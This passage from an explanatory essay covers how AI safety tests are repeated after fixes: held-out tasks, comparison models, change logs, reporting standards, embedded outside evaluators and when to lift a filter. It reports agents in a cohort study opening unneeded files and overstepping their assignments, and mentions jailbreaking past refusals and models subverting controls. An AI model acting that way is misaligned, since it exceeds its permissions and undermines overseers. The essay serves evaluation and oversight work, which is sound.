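The held-out tasks must be ones the developer has not seen. One good method is to write 200 tasks before the first test and lock away a random half. The two halves should then be equally hard, apart from a chance difference of a few points. However, the writers' favorite tricks may appear in both halves, and a fix that covers only those tricks will then look broader than it is. Having different people write new tasks later avoids this problem, but nobody will know how hard those tasks are until the original version has attempted them.

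Writing held-out tasks takes expensive expert time, and outsiders cannot easily check the quality of a secret test. The tasks may also leak when testers run them on a service whose operator keeps the conversations. Once the developer has studied the failures and trained on them, the test is no longer held out, so the next round needs new tasks.

If the original version no longer exists, testers can partly replace it with an unremediated comparison model, meaning one that nobody has changed between the two tests. An open-weight model is ideal, since a commercial model might change without notice. Suppose the comparison model scored 50 in March and 38 in July, while the developer's product went from 60 to 20. The comparison model's 12-point fall must have come from differences in the testing, such as harder tasks or weaker tools. If those differences also lowered the product's score by 12 points,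 the developer's changes account for the other 28 points of its fall. This assumption is the method's main weakness, because losing tools may lower a stronger model's score by more or less than a weaker model's. The method is otherwise cheap, and it adds no hazard because the comparison model's weights are already public.

Finally, a reader needs a dated log of changes. It serves the same purpose as an exposure history in epidemiology, such as the record of which Omaha homes had received new soil when each child took a blood test. A useful entry would give the date, the versions before and after, what changed in the model or the service, which users it affected, and which finding prompted it. Without that finding, a reader can't tell remediation from a routine update. The log should also record changes to the test, including repaired tasks and new scoring rules.

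Logs take little work if staff keep them as they go, but they may be incomplete or wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safeguard that was not running where it should have been. A log of what staff intended would not have shown this, so automatic checks should confirm which safeguards were active. Attackers could use a public log to learn which filter the developer has just loosened, and competitors could use it to learn training methods. The developer can publish a short version and show the full one to an outside reviewer.

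The cohort study by Jiang and Colditz is close to such a history for AI agents. They recorded each agent's underlying model, version and configuration at the start, then automatically logged every action it took. In a separate experiment, they gave 200 agents 18 tasks each and told the agents which files they needed. The agents opened files they did not need in 32% of the first six tasks and 19% of the later twelve. The share of tasks in which they looked outside their folder or otherwise overstepped the assignment stayed at 17% to 19%. The underlying models had not changed, so a log of the developer's changes would not explain every change in behavior. Testers should also record how much work an agent has already done. The study does not track remediation, because it treats the underlying model as fixed from the start.

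### What published reports record

Readers outside the company usually depend on the developer's model report, or system card. McCaslin and colleagues drew up the STREAM reporting standard in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A report can meet each of its 28 criteria fully, partly or not at all. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a developer can comply fully while describing a poor test.

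STREAM requires developers to report which version they tested, whether it was identical to the released version, and whether it had all of the released version's safeguards. To get full credit, developers who tested only other versions must also estimate how much the released version differs in capability. Other criteria cover which safeguards were active, whether testers tried to bypass them, and how testers elicited the model's abilities. Developers must also give results under different conditions, such as with weaker safeguards, or disclose that they did no such tests.

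None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers what has changed since the last test. The closest two cover differences between the tested and released versions and departures from the test designer's recommended method. STREAM also counts only what appears in a single document. A reader comparing the safeguards listed in two fully compliant reports could notice a new filter but might not learn that the developer had added it because of the first result.

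A short addition would close this gap. The developer would name its previous test for the same hazard, list the changes since then to the model, the service and the test, and give the earlier version's score on the current test.

Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped create STREAM, checked how far three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, met the standard. They counted 23 criteria, apparently by merging alternatives such as those for human and automated grading. Sixteen of the criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven.

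Those totals use the best example of each practice from any of the three reports, so they overstate how well each report did on its own. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

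None of the reports gave the full elicitation details that a second team would need for a true rerun. Nor did any specify concretely what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion about the model's capability. A developer that states this in advance can't easily dismiss the first test after running a second. Reed and colleagues suspect that companies withhold elicitation details partly because the details could help attackers or competitors. They suggest that companies show the full details to an independent party, which can then confirm publicly that the work met good standards.

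All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have followed it. The reports were also among the most detailed of their time, so other companies' reports were probably worse. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving, and reports from late 2026 may be better. The problem extends beyond biology. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed earlier work on general-purpose models and found that evaluation reports fell short on reproducibility, accessibility and accountability.

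Developers could record changes between successive tests of a model the way METR (2026) did in its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic issued two versions of the report, dated February 11 and March 3, and METR published a separate review of each. Both reviews have an appendix that sets out the differences between the two reviews, so a reader who finds that they disagree can see why.

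### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators could fill some of these gaps if they had access to the earlier versions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside teams often tested only the final version, shortly before release. If the developer had already found and fixed a hazard in an earlier version, those teams were measuring the system after remediation, whether they knew it or not.

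In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work with company equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

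A developer with the right to redact can still remove a great deal from a report. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which at least lets readers know how much they are taking on trust. A comparison of two model versions would probably have the same problem, since the details that explain a change in behavior are often about training.

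OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, in a pilot that covers training, evaluations and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviors such as deception.

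Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. By early December, Apollo Research was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo could say so because its agreement lets it publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. That right is valuable for repeated tests because readers who know what the evaluators could not examine are less likely to be falsely reassured by a mild result.

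It is unclear whether either company lets evaluators retest an earlier version. Employee-like access may include archived snapshots if ordinary employees can run them. At OpenAI, evaluators could presumably run them only if the agreed scope included them. Apollo's staff should see several successive versions if OpenAI updates its models during the pilot, but that would not help with findings from before they arrived. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said repeatable tests matter alongside access. An agreement designed for repeatable testing would give evaluators an explicit right to rerun earlier versions and state how long the developer must keep them.

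### Combining results from before and after a fix

A reviewer with several results should begin by sorting them by system version, with the safeguards that were active in each test. Suppose that the fix in the crossed example was refusal training, and that testers also obtained a pre-mitigation copy of the changed version:

| Version | Refusal training added after the first test? | Old test | New test |
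|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 60 | 55 |
| Changed | Yes | 20 | 45 |
| Changed, pre-mitigation copy | No | 59 | 54 |

The reviewer should report three conclusions separately. The original hazard was real, because the first version completed more than half the tasks on both tests. The current service is somewhat safer, but it still completes about 45% of unfamiliar tasks. If someone removed the refusal training, almost all of the original hazard would return. The statement that "the score fell from 60 to 20" is true, but it would mislead most readers about both the current service and the underlying model.

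The reviewer may be more confident in some of the three conclusions than in others. A large, well-documented first test might leave little doubt about the original hazard, while the pre-mitigation copy was tested only briefly and with weak elicitation. The estimate of what would return is then probably too low, and the reviewer should say so alongside that estimate without weakening the other two conclusions.

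Pooling scores makes sense only for repeated runs of the same version on the same test under the same conditions. Even then, including a score that prompted a fix can bias the average. If the original version scored 60, prompting a fix, and then 54 on a rerun, the average of 57 still includes half of any luck that raised the first score. The rerun score alone is noisier than the average but avoids this bias because it didn't prompt the fix.

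When two teams get different scores for the same version, their results really disagree, and averaging the scores would hide that. For capability, the higher score usually deserves more weight if the successes are genuine, since a low score may only reflect weak elicitation. For propensity, a high rate of misbehavior in one setting and a low rate in another can both be correct, so the reviewer should report both rates with the conditions of each test.

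Some reports will not identify the version tested. Their results are still some evidence about the service on the day of the test, but a reviewer can't use them to reject an earlier finding.

### Deciding whether to lift a safeguard

These distinctions matter most when somebody proposes removing a safeguard because recent test scores are low. In the invented hacking case, suppose security firms complain that the filter blocks their legitimate work, and a manager argues that the product no longer needs it because the July service completed only 4 of 50 tasks. The July team tested the service with the filter on, so the score may be low because the filter works, which would be a reason to keep it.

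The decision depends on how much the hazard would increase without the filter, so the developer has to test the service with the filter off, in a closed environment. If the score rises only from 4 to 5, the filter seems to add little protection. If it rises to 25, the filter is preventing most of the hazard.

Removing one safeguard at a time can still mislead. Suppose the model would complete 30 tasks with no safeguards, and that the filter and the refusal training each block the same 26. The model completes 4 tasks with both in place and still completes 4 with either one removed, so each looks unnecessary. Two teams could each reasonably drop one safeguard, and the model would then complete all 30 tasks. The developer should therefore also test with every safeguard off.

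The testers should also attack the service with jailbreaks while the filter is off. In a test with plain requests, the filter may look redundant because the model refuses everything the filter would have caught. Once a jailbreak gets past the refusals, the filter may be the only safeguard left.

Sometimes the developer should lift the safeguard. A rerun of the original snapshot might show that the March score was a mistake, for instance because the model had copied leaked answers and could not do the tasks without them. Or the model itself might no longer be hazardous. The best evidence would be a pre-mitigation version that fails the tasks even after further training and thorough elicitation. In both cases the filter hinders legitimate users and prevents little harm. A developer may also reasonably accept a small increase in danger for a large benefit to defenders, but it first needs to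 know how large the increase is.

Changing a risk threshold can make old results look milder without any new test. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds. The one for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The company also loosened the biology safeguards on a public model in 2026, though the article does not establish that the new wording led to that decision. The new threshold may be better, but a reviewer who reads that a model is "below the threshold" should check whether the model or the threshold changed, and compare the old and new results against both versions.

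If the developer decides to remove the filter, it can start with vetted security firms and keep the filter on for everyone else. It should record the date and reason in the change log, and decide in advance which test score or pattern of misuse would make it restore the filter. This plan works only for a service the developer controls, not for a model whose weights it has published.
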